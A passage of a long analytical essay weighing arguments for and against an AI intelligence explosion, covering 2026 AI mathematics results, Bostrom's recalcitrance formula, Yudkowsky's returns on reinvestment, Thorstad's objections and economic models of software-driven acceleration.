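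The two scores aren't perfectly comparable, because Epoch revised the test in between. They also cover only the upper end of the human range. Most people would score zero on Tier 4, so a model that scored 5% was already far beyond the average person. The 14 months between the scores therefore aren't equivalent to the 49 years in chess.

OpenAI then moved from test questions to unsolved problems. On 6 October 2026 it released 372 papers on open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of them solve the problem completely and another 27% solve special cases. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded on roughly one in eleven. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average.

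By early December, 32 of the 100 open mathematics problems mentioned most often in papers had been solved within six months, by djbinder's count. Mathematicians had solved fewer than that between 1992 and 2025, and never more than four in a year. djbinder also checked whether AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

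Some of the recent solutions came from people with heavy AI assistance, and it can be hard to tell what each contributed. Epoch AI counts an open problem as "solved by AI" only if AI clearly contributed the core ideas. It refused to count one solution because an author thought it practically impossible to sharply separate the human and AI reasoning.

Counting the open problems an AI has solved also makes progress look more sudden than it is. No mathematician has managed to solve these problems, so an AI slightly worse than the best mathematicians would solve hardly any of them. A slightly better AI could solve many, and so could one that is equally good but cheap enough to run on 4,000 problems. In either case, the count would jump even if the AI's ability had risen smoothly.

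Other abilities haven't kept pace with mathematics. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). OpenAI's announcement lists its scores as 98% on research mathematics and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he has no doubt that people who understood the new ideas could find some.

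### Did language models refute the small gap?

In 2025, before most of these results, forum users argued about whether language models had already proved Yudkowsky wrong. Over several years, models had improved from poor to fairly good, passing through many intermediate levels, and they had still not reached Einstein's level.

Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". But he pointed out that crossing it had taken about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, with GPT-4o or o1. He had also won a bet against peers who expected slower progress.

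Some of Yudkowsky's defenders thought he had conceded too much. They read the 2008 essay as a claim about how far intelligence can exceed Einstein's, which doesn't depend on how slowly machines reach Einstein's level. Yudkowsky replied that he had been wrong about how long machines would take to pass from the weakest human level to the strongest, but that he hadn't changed his mind about how far beyond it they could go.

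Five years is quick compared with the 49 the field spent on chess, but slow compared with the fast takeoff Yudkowsky once described, which would take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Scott Alexander similarly imagined a toy AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. The proof has now arrived, but it followed years of visible improvement in models, and no AI has started building such a ring.

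A commenter on Yudkowsky's side blamed the slow stretch on how companies train language models. The models first learn by imitating human text, and the internet has plenty of ordinary writing but very little by geniuses, so imitation takes them quickly to an ordinary level and further gains are harder. On this view the delay was specific to one method, and a different kind of AI might still go quickly from village idiot to Einstein. Another commenter objected that there had been no slowdown to explain, since measures such as METR's time horizon (the length of the tasks that AI can complete) had kept rising smoothly.

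The 2026 results in mathematics fit the second view better, because the models passed quickly through the level where imitation should have slowed them. Mathematics may be a favourable case, though. A computer can check many answers and proofs, so a model can learn from its own attempts after it runs out of human examples, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games. The quality of a business plan or a theory of history is harder to check automatically.

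Bostrom was wrong that machines would cross the human range in a "few moments", at least for this kind of AI. The weaker claim, that the human range is short compared with the whole course of machine progress, has held up well in mathematics but is still unsettled for most other work.

### Would a little more than Einstein be a lot more?

Even if machines approach the top of the human range gradually, their achievements might still jump. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, a 2024 forum post, argues this from Einstein's career. In 1905, while working full-time at the Swiss patent office, Einstein proposed light quanta, explained Brownian motion, introduced special relativity and derived E = mc². His brain had the same basic design as other physicists' brains, and he had nowhere near three times their training. If a small difference between brains made such a large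 difference to his physics, an AI slightly better than Einstein might achieve far more than he did, even without improving itself.

Commenters suggested other explanations. For example, Einstein may have been only slightly ahead of his rivals, but whoever is ahead gets to the available discoveries first. Similarly, a runner who wins every race by a tenth of a second takes all the gold medals without being much faster than the runner-up.

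Evolution may also have left most human brains badly tuned for physics, since abstract reasoning was of little use for hunting. Einstein's brain could then have just happened to be better tuned. AI companies deliberately tune their models for abstract reasoning, so they have probably already made most of these easy gains and would not see a sudden jump at Einstein's level.

Einstein is a single example, and he fits all of these explanations. The post is convincing about achievements, since a small lead can decide who makes a discovery, but it is much weaker evidence that intelligence itself would increase suddenly.

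### Years on the calendar

How many years machines take to cross the human range depends on how fast the inputs grow as well as on how wide the range is. In chess, ratings rose by about 430 points a decade while computers improved exponentially. If the computing power available for chess grew a hundredfold every decade, it would have grown about six-billion-fold over 49 years. At the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same increase takes less than ten years. The comparison is loose, because effective compute also includes better algorithms, but it suggests that the crossing times from board games are too long to serve as forecasts for today's AI.

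People did most of the research behind all of these crossings, from the draughts programs to the language models. AI Impacts notes that past crossing times are less informative if future gains come from recursive self-improvement, which could run on a very different timescale. The decades-long crossings in the table therefore don't rule out an explosion. The fast rise in mathematics doesn't demonstrate one either, because a company can produce such a rise by spending more on chips and researchers, even if its models contribute little to their successors.

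For Chalmers's version of the argument, the passage from the weakest to the strongest human performance matters most in AI research, and none of these tasks measures that directly. Mathematics is probably a better guide than chess, since mathematics and AI research both involve long chains of reasoning and new ideas. But AI researchers also have to wait for experiments, which is rarely necessary in mathematics.

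The time machines take to pass through the human range also affects how much warning people get. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a forum discussion, describes it as the time between AI capable enough to matter economically and AI capable enough to threaten human survival. Chess players had decades to get used to programs that were good but beatable, but mathematicians had only 16 months between the Olympiad gold medals and the Riemann hypothesis.

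## Do diminishing returns stop self-improvement from accelerating?

Human researchers took about 49 years to improve chess programs from beginner level to better than any person. If AI systems did the research, each improvement would add to the research effort going into the next one, but the next one might also be harder to find. Progress speeds up only if the effort grows faster than the difficulty.

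### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reduced this contest to one formula:

Rate of change of intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of this weighted effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one point. If a team puts in 100 units of effort a year and each point takes 20, the system gains five points a year.

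A self-improving system supplies some of the effort itself. Suppose it supplies all the effort, and that a system twice as intelligent supplies twice as much. The outcome then depends on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence rises. In this table, intelligence starts at 1 and at first grows by 1 unit a year.

| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years | Growth |
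|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | Infinite | – | – | Singular |
| Stays the same | 2.7 | 20 | 22,000 | Exponential |
| Rises by 41% | 2.25 | 6.25 | 36 | Faster than linear, slower than exponential |
| Doubles | 2 | 4 | 11 | Linear |

*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* derives the singular and exponential cases from Bostrom's formula. Benthall (2017) adds the linear case in *Don't Fear the Reaper*. He thinks recalcitrance may well rise, because a system would make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for the rest.

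If recalcitrance is constant, each unit of improvement takes the same amount of effort. Going from 100 to 200 therefore takes a hundred times as much effort as going from 1 to 2, and each doubling takes twice as much as the one before. Growth is still exponential, because the system's effort doubles as well.

Bostrom's illustration uses falling recalcitrance. Suppose a team working at constant effort doubles a system's intelligence every 18 months. Each doubling adds twice as many units as the last for the same effort, so recalcitrance halves each time. Then suppose the system comes to contribute as much as the whole team, and contributes more as it improves. From that point, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out that Bostrom offered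 his equations "for illustration only" and expected the model to fail near the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner.

The formula doesn't show which row of the table is realistic, but Bostrom gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance. According to *Superintelligence 6*, another part of the reading guide to his book, he thought that a single missing insight might make a nearly complete system work, that a machine able to read could quickly absorb the internet, and that its owners could buy it far more hardware. A participant in the guide's discussion objected that developers would probably use up these easy gains before reaching human-level AI. Language models have largely proved the objection right, since they learned from much of the internet long before they could match experts at anything.

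Bostrom relied more on optimization power. He expected it to rise after "crossover", the point where a system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. The reading guide shows how far a useful product can be from crossover. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, staff who spent 0.5% of their working hours on searches would save 0.05% of their time. The next improvement would arrive only 1.0005 times as fast.

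### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much further improvement a mind gets when it uses its gains in intelligence to make itself more intelligent. He calls this disputed quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

He introduces the idea with the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Physicists use *k* for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in such a reaction leads to. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut the reaction down.

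For AI, *k* would be the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement leads to. If *k* is 0.5, one unit leads to half a unit, then a quarter, and the total never passes 2. If *k* is 1.1, the gains grow by 10% each time round and never die out. Yudkowsky sketches three possibilities:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is well below 1. Suppose improvement rises only with the logarithm of effort, so that a million units of effort buy 6 units of improvement. Adding those 6 units to the effort raises the improvement from 6 to about 6.000003.
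- In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its gains, and growth speeds up gradually.
- In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1, and the system can reinvest quickly, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

Yudkowsky favours the last, partly because of how human brains evolved. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains and use about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with less energy. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would then favour smaller brains, just as people whose rooms are already bright enough spend less on lighting after they buy efficient bulbs. But our ancestors' brains grew, so Yudkowsky infers that better brain design made extra brain tissue more valuable.

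The fossil record also counts against the idea that self-improvement would fizzle out. Getting from *Australopithecus* to modern humans did not take a hundredfold increase in brain size, and the later part, from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, did not take ten times as long as the earlier part. Yudkowsky argues that if blind evolution kept producing gains under steady pressure, a mind that applied its own growing intelligence to improving itself should make gains faster and faster.

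The brain evidence makes a fizzle at or below the human level less likely, but it can't distinguish a combustion from an explosion. Yudkowsky partly concedes that it supports only a modest conclusion. We can infer very little from it about the size of the returns, and it concerns reproductive success as well as intelligence. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, so the benefit of a bigger brain may have levelled off. The record also stops at the human level, while the argument for an explosion needs good returns above it. Yudkowsky accepts that the difficulty of improving a mind is almost certainly different for evolution and for engineers.

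### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad makes the most detailed philosophical case that growth would slow down. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes that self-improving machines would gain intelligence at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and humanity's fate depended on them.

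He points out that exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms but not in percentage terms, and that it can be slow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Most models of an intelligence explosion therefore use a percentage growth rate that rises over time.

Thorstad doubts the claim for five reasons. He thinks that it is extraordinary but lacks extraordinary evidence, ideas become harder to find, bottlenecks slow growth, physical constraints also limit it, and intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

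His point about extraordinary claims is that rapid growth often stops. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion and growing more slowly.

A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Thorstad's paper, replied that accelerating growth is one of the more robust patterns in economic history. Ord cites Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that over the last million years, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. With such a long precedent, accelerating growth is hard to call extraordinary in itself. But population growth stopped accelerating when richer families chose to have fewer children. Companies that can copy AI workers may not make the same choice, but the argument for continued acceleration would then rest on how AI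 differs from people rather than on the historical trend.

Another commenter asked why growth must be "sustained" when a few days might be enough. Thorstad answered that a short burst would resemble population growth since 1800, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. But the size of the rise matters more than how long it lasts, since a thousandfold rise in intelligence would be a break in history whether it took three days or three years.

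Thorstad notes that if a tenth of an algorithm's running time can't shrink, the algorithm can get at most ten times faster. In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that intelligent agents look for ways around their bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy didn't stop growing when it ran short of something in the Middle Ages. A programmer can also replace an algorithm with one that skips the slow part. This weakens the claim that one obstacle is enough to halt an explosion. It is a weaker reply to the claim that obstacles cause delays, because getting around a shortage of electricity may mean building power stations.

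Physical constraints are easiest to see in chips. Thorstad notes that the best circuits use transistors only about ten times the diameter of an atom, that denser circuits are hard to keep cool, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Bostrom's calculations, which MIRI quotes against another critic, suggest that physics allows machines to be much faster than brains. Light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals, and transistors switch faster than neurons fire by a similar factor. A mind running a million times faster than ours would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. This comparison shows how far machines could outpace brains, but it relies on transistors that already exist, and Thorstad's point is about how much further chips can improve.

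Benthall looks for limits in prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. A system can make its calculations more accurate only until they are exact, and it can run faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It can't rationally change its "prior", the expectations it holds before it sees any data. The remaining way to improve is to get better data, which it has to collect from the world. Benthall concludes that a system can't improve much by rewriting its own code alone. The limits on accuracy and speed exist, but he doesn't show that any present system is near them. The limit on priors applies to a single ideal reasoner but not to a chain of machines, because each machine can use everything it has learned to choose a better prior for its successor. His point about data is stronger, because collecting data can be slow even for a very intelligent system.

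Thorstad's remaining reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. He reports that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

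Ord shows that progress in chess and Go can look linear or exponential, depending on the scale. Ratings in these games are logarithms of playing strength, so if a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly while its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow tenfold. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure that has risen exponentially, and the odds of winning are such a measure. But they don't prove him wrong about intelligence, because nobody has shown that they measure it better than the rating does. For an intelligence explosion, the useful measure would be how much AI research a system can do.

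### His objections to Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad also examines the arguments for sustained growth, since a good enough one could outweigh the reasons for doubt. Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis (that more intelligence brings at least proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems), and supports it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. *Against the singularity hypothesis* objects that one example from the earliest days of computing can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Turing worked before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Many of his contemporaries may also have been more intelligent but unable to design a computer, so the example may show the effect of design skill rather than intelligence.

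Both objections succeed against the example. Chalmers can avoid the second by starting his chain from design skill, as he does in another version of the argument, but he still needs evidence that returns hold up over many generations.

Thorstad argues that several of Bostrom's scenarios are plausible but too small to produce an intelligence explosion. A machine might well improve by reading the Library of Congress, for example, but humanity already has that library and it "has only taken us so far". Thorstad thinks other scenarios, such as a single software insight that produces superintelligence, merely restate the hope that an explosion will happen. *Superintelligence 6*, which does not argue against an explosion in general, also finds Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff weak. Assessing Bostrom's historical evidence, which comes from computer chips, requires a closer look at what it means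 for ideas to become harder to find.

### Harder ideas and linear science

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, and those that remain are warier and swim deeper. He gives three examples:

| Field | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs in the United States | 1950s to 2000s | Approvals per billion dollars of research, after inflation, fell from over 40 to less than 1 |
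| Farming in developed countries | 1971 to 1991 | Research spending rose by over 60%, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15% |
| Computer chips | 1971 to 2014 | The research effort behind each doubling of chip capacity rose 18-fold |

He argues that using AIs as researchers wouldn't remove the problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder for any researcher to make. AIs could still help, since part of the difficulty for people is mastering an ever larger body of knowledge, which machines do well.

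Chollet draws a stronger conclusion from similar evidence. In the essay that MIRI quotes, he treats science as the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, since it builds on its own results. He calls modern scientific progress "measurably linear", even though researchers need ever more training and work in ever narrower fields. He thinks physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics was moving little faster when he wrote than in 1920. He even denies that any complex real-world system grows by a constant percentage.

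Yudkowsky replied that the growth of world GDP refutes this. It has been roughly exponential for a long time, so every input the economy needs has either kept up or been replaced. He broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science, but blamed bureaucracy, which he didn't expect to slow a single unified agent.

The two series measure different things. World GDP is the value of everything people produce for sale in a year, and it rises with more workers and machines as well as with better ideas. Progress in physics has no agreed unit, so Chollet's comparison of half-centuries depends on how important he thinks the discoveries were. Scientific progress can be linear while output grows exponentially. Suppose scientists make two important discoveries a year and each raises output by 1%. The total number of discoveries grows linearly (2, 4, 6, 8), while output grows exponentially at about 2% a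 year.

GDP is therefore a counterexample to Chollet's general claim that nothing complex grows exponentially, but not to his claim about science. It also doesn't show that growth would accelerate in percentage terms. Chollet's example from mathematics is weaker now, because the slow pace under human researchers was not a fixed property of the subject. In djbinder's count of the open problems that papers mention most often, more were solved in six months of 2026, during a wave of AI results, than between 1992 and 2025.

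### When better technology does the research

A commenter on *Summary* made the best reply to Thorstad's pond. Even if every doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, AI research labour might grow faster than the difficulty. Economists have an equation that makes this precise. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995, and Ord explains how people now apply it to AI:

Rate of progress = constant × (research labour)^λ × (technology)^(1−β)

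The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for some researchers repeating each other's work or spending their time coordinating. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only 41% more.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team keeps improving technology by the same percentage each year. If β is 0.5, the team's yearly rate of improvement falls by 29% every time technology doubles. With a fixed number of researchers, any β above 0 makes percentage growth slow, as Thorstad expects.

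AI changes the equation by making labour depend on technology. Suppose "technology" means how efficiently AI software uses its chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so labour is proportional to technology. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to technology raised to the power λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, even though ideas still get harder to find.

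Let *T* be the time the first doubling takes. A billionfold rise is about 30 doublings.

| λ − β | First doubling | 10th doubling | 30th doubling | Time for a billionfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | *T* | 0.54*T* | 0.13*T* | About 13*T* |
| 0 | *T* | *T* | *T* | About 30*T* |
| −0.1 | *T* | 1.9*T* | 7.5*T* | About 97*T* |

Technology grows without limit in all three rows, but its percentage growth rate rises only in the top row. In the bottom row, each doubling takes 7% longer than the one before.

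The top row includes cases with severe diminishing returns. If λ is 1 and β is 0.9, each doubling of technology takes 87% more research labour than the last. Growth still accelerates, because each doubling also provides 100% more labour. Diminishing returns prevent acceleration only if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, and researchers have begun to estimate whether it does in AI.

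Even the bottom row can be fast. If the first doubling takes a month, the billionfold rise takes about eight years.

For simplicity, the equation keeps λ and β constant over the whole rise and assumes that chips, electricity and time for experiments never run short. Ord adds that diminishing returns can never stop growth completely in this equation because of its mathematical form, not because of any finding about the world. In reality, β might be small at first and then rise steeply near the best possible software, which could move a process from the top row of the table to the bottom one.

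### What the history of chips shows

This equation changes how to interpret the chip figures that Thorstad uses against an explosion. If chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled 21 or 22 times, which is about a three-million-fold rise. An 18-fold rise in research effort over that time is about 14% more effort per doubling.

If chips did the research, and twice the capacity meant twice the research labour, each doubling would increase labour by 100%. An extra 14% would be enough to keep progress steady, so progress would accelerate strongly. This conclusion doesn't depend on λ, because the 14% is the extra labour that chip companies actually needed, including any that duplicated other people's work.

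The calculation shows that an 18-fold fall in research productivity is small next to a three-million-fold rise in what the research produced, so the fall by itself isn't strong evidence against acceleration. It doesn't show that a chip explosion is coming. Chip companies also need factories and rare machinery, which don't multiply when transistors do, and progress near the size of an atom may be much harder than it was in 1971.

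How improvement is measured also affects Thorstad's dispute with Bostrom. Bostrom defended falling recalcitrance by supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. *Against the singularity hypothesis* correctly replies that the effort was far from constant, and infers that hardware recalcitrance rose. But recalcitrance is effort per unit of improvement, not per doubling. A doubling in 2014 took 18 times as much effort as a doubling in 1971, but added about three million times as much capacity. The effort per unit of capacity therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000, so Bostrom was roughly right about the direction of change.

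Thorstad's other, better objection to the same passage is that Bostrom draws a conclusion about the intelligence of AI from the capacity of computers. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip doesn't make an AI twice as intelligent. Better chips may add little to research labour if it depends mainly on how intelligent each AI is, but they may add a great deal if it depends on how many AI researchers the chips can run.

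### A test that stops at 100%

Some critics try to infer diminishing returns directly from AI test scores. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) cites scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The yearly gain in the best models' scores fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. He concludes that AI research is yielding less and less, and that this counts against an intelligence explosion.

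The conclusion doesn't follow, because nobody can score more than 100% on MMLU. Gains have to shrink as scores approach the top, however fast the models are improving. Here is an invented model that halves its error rate every year:

| Year | Score | Gain in points | Average questions per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | – | 2.5 |
| 1 | 80% | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 95% | 5 | 20 |
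| 4 | 97.5% | 2.5 | 40 |

The model's yearly gains are shrinking, but the number of questions it answers for each mistake is growing exponentially. Ord, however, warns that measures like the one in the last column can exaggerate progress. If a model stopped making mistakes altogether, the number of questions per mistake would become infinite, but the model would only have reached 100% on one test.

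El Louadi also argues that in a real explosion each improvement should take less effort than the last, whereas AI companies keep spending more. Their rising costs are better evidence than the test scores, and they fit Thorstad's view that ideas become harder to find. But an explosion doesn't require costs to fall. With λ at 1 and β at 0.9, each doubling takes more effort than the last, yet progress still accelerates. El Louadi also says that people, not models, devised every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025. If so, his figures come from a period when better AI contributed little to developing its successors, and they can't show what would happen once it contributed a lot.

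## Could many AIs no cleverer than people set off an explosion?

In Good's chain, each machine is a better designer than the one before, but an explosion might also come from numbers alone. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 10,000 AI researchers, each about as good as a human one. The AIs find a way to do the same thinking with half as many calculations, so the chips can now run 20,000 of them. If those 20,000 find another saving of the same size, there will be 40,000. AI labour is the number of chips multiplied by how efficiently the software uses them, so it can grow through efficiency alone, without more chips or more intelligent AIs.

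If this loop kept AI progress accelerating while the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. It could happen quickly because nobody would have to build a chip factory first.

AI researchers might be numerous from the start, because training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the chips used for training could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, and many millions within a few years. But they say the first AIs able to do research might need thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

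### Returns to research

Eth and Davidson's toy model of the loop starts with one AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. Whether the loop then speeds up depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

| Papers per doubling, compared with the last | Papers for the first three doublings | Months for each | Returns to research |
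|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as many | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| Twice as many | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 times as many | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.71 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. In the top row, the difficulty grows faster than the number of AIs, so each doubling takes 50% longer than the last. In the bottom row, the number of AIs grows faster than the difficulty, so each doubling takes only 75% as long as the last. The doubling times in that row add up to eight months, at which point efficiency would become infinite, so the model has to fail before then.

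The last column gives the returns to research, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose each doubling in efficiency takes *m* times as many papers as the last. The running total of papers eventually also grows *m*-fold with each doubling, so the returns are log 2 ÷ log *m*. The number of AIs doubles each time, so each doubling takes *m*/2 times as long as the one before. These times shrink if *m* is below 2, which is exactly when the returns are above one. In the growth equation, the returns are λ ÷ β, so the condition is the same as λ > β.

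Progress can be very fast even if it never accelerates. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With returns of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year. With returns of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days, and infinitely many doublings would fit into three months if the returns never fell.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of the returns in several fields, most of them from Epoch AI.

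| Field | Central estimate of returns |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles of the "satisfiability" type | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last estimate is very rough. It compares a typical improvement of 28% a year in algorithms of all kinds with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Image recognition, probably the field in the table most relevant to today's AI, has a range of 0.8 to 2.4.

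These studies mostly leave out new capabilities and improvements that engineers make after the main training run. Allowing for both, Eth and Davidson put the returns for AI software at 1 to 4. They then lower this to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and a software intelligence explosion would not have that help. The lower range is centered near 1 on a logarithmic scale, so their evidence makes acceleration plausible without making it likely.

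Ord, who calls this a labour explosion, regards the model as something of a lower bound on growth, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that helped more than running extra copies. He is right if extra copies are as useful as the model assumes, but if they are less useful, the model could overestimate growth.

### A century in a decade

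Large numbers of AIs doing research could transform science even without a self-sustaining loop. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that they would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

The argument starts from two growth rates: about 4% a year for human research effort, and about 25-fold a year for the amount of AI work that companies can run. AI work grows this fast because the computing power for running models grows 2.5-fold a year and the cost of a given level of performance falls about tenfold. In late 2022, for example, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text), and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04.

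With growth rates this far apart, AI would suddenly go from a minor contributor to the main one. If AI did 1% as much research as people do, at 25-fold annual growth it would do about a quarter as much a year later and nearly six times as much the year after that.

Forethought calculates that a century of progress in a decade would take a 600-fold increase in research effort, or almost a doubling every year. This allows for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. In its cautious scenario, training runs stop growing and no software feedback loop appears, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year once it matches the human total. After a decade, it is ten million times as large.

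The obvious objection is that physical experiments are slow. Forethought allows for this by raising the required increase to 10,000-fold, which is still only a thousandth of the increase in the cautious scenario. It also notes that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for a standstill in medicine.

The averaging is the least convincing step. A century of progress in mathematics and a few years of progress in medicine would not feel like a century of technological progress to a patient. The 10,000-fold figure is also a guess. If some experiments take five years to run, more thinking would not make them faster.

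Forethought gives roughly even odds that a software feedback loop would make progress accelerate, but its main conclusion doesn't depend on the loop. Even steadily slowing growth could multiply research effort 600-fold. Forethought does assume that AIs will be able to do almost all the thinking that research requires, so that adding more AIs would increase the amount of research done.

### Do weak researchers add up?

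The equation behind these forecasts treats researchers as interchangeable. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that this has an absurd consequence: a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Having many workers helps most when a good answer is easy to recognise. A thousand students could test a thousand small changes to a program, for example, and keep the fastest version. They would be much less useful for deciding which question to spend a year on, because they might not recognise the best suggestion even if one of them made it.

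Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into many tasks and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. An explosion needs both to rise fast enough, and fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

Suppose AI becomes far more efficient but can do only 90% of research tasks. If every project needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, research can go at most ten times as fast as before, even if people spend all their time on the remaining 10%. Economists call this a Baumol effect, where the activities that don't improve come to determine the overall pace. The limit is higher if researchers can partly make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another, as Tadepalli assumes in his main estimate.

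| Share of tasks AI can do | Greatest possible speed-up, fixed proportions | Greatest possible speed-up, Tadepalli's main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | About 130,000 times |

Suppose instead that AI learns to do nearly everything but never needs less computing power to do it. If the chips can do the work of 1,000 people, total research labour can never exceed the human staff plus 1,000. Learning new tasks only spreads that fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

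Each kind of progress has its own returns to research, and both have to be above one. Tadepalli estimated them from recent trends and ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges he considered plausible.

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Above one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% of simulations |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% of simulations |
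| Both together | – | – | 49% of simulations |

The efficiency estimate compares two growth rates. Each year, software became about 2.5 times as efficient and research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. The return is barely above one because these rates are so close, and lowering it by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model.

An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not a probability, because it depends on his ranges, which he chose to cover the published evidence. The simulations are more informative about which condition is likely to fail. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of them.

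The rate of efficiency progress is also the main source of uncertainty. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

Published estimates of this rate differ more than tenfold. One study that Tadepalli uses finds that language models became thousands of times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but that most of the improvement came from changes that work better on larger models. Improvements that don't depend on size multiplied efficiency only about 2.6-fold. If only those counted, the efficiency returns would be about 0.1. This is a serious problem for a software intelligence explosion, because a company with a fixed stock of chips can't keep building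 larger models to benefit from the other changes. But 2.6-fold is probably too low a figure for the future, since companies already have very large models on which to look for further improvements.

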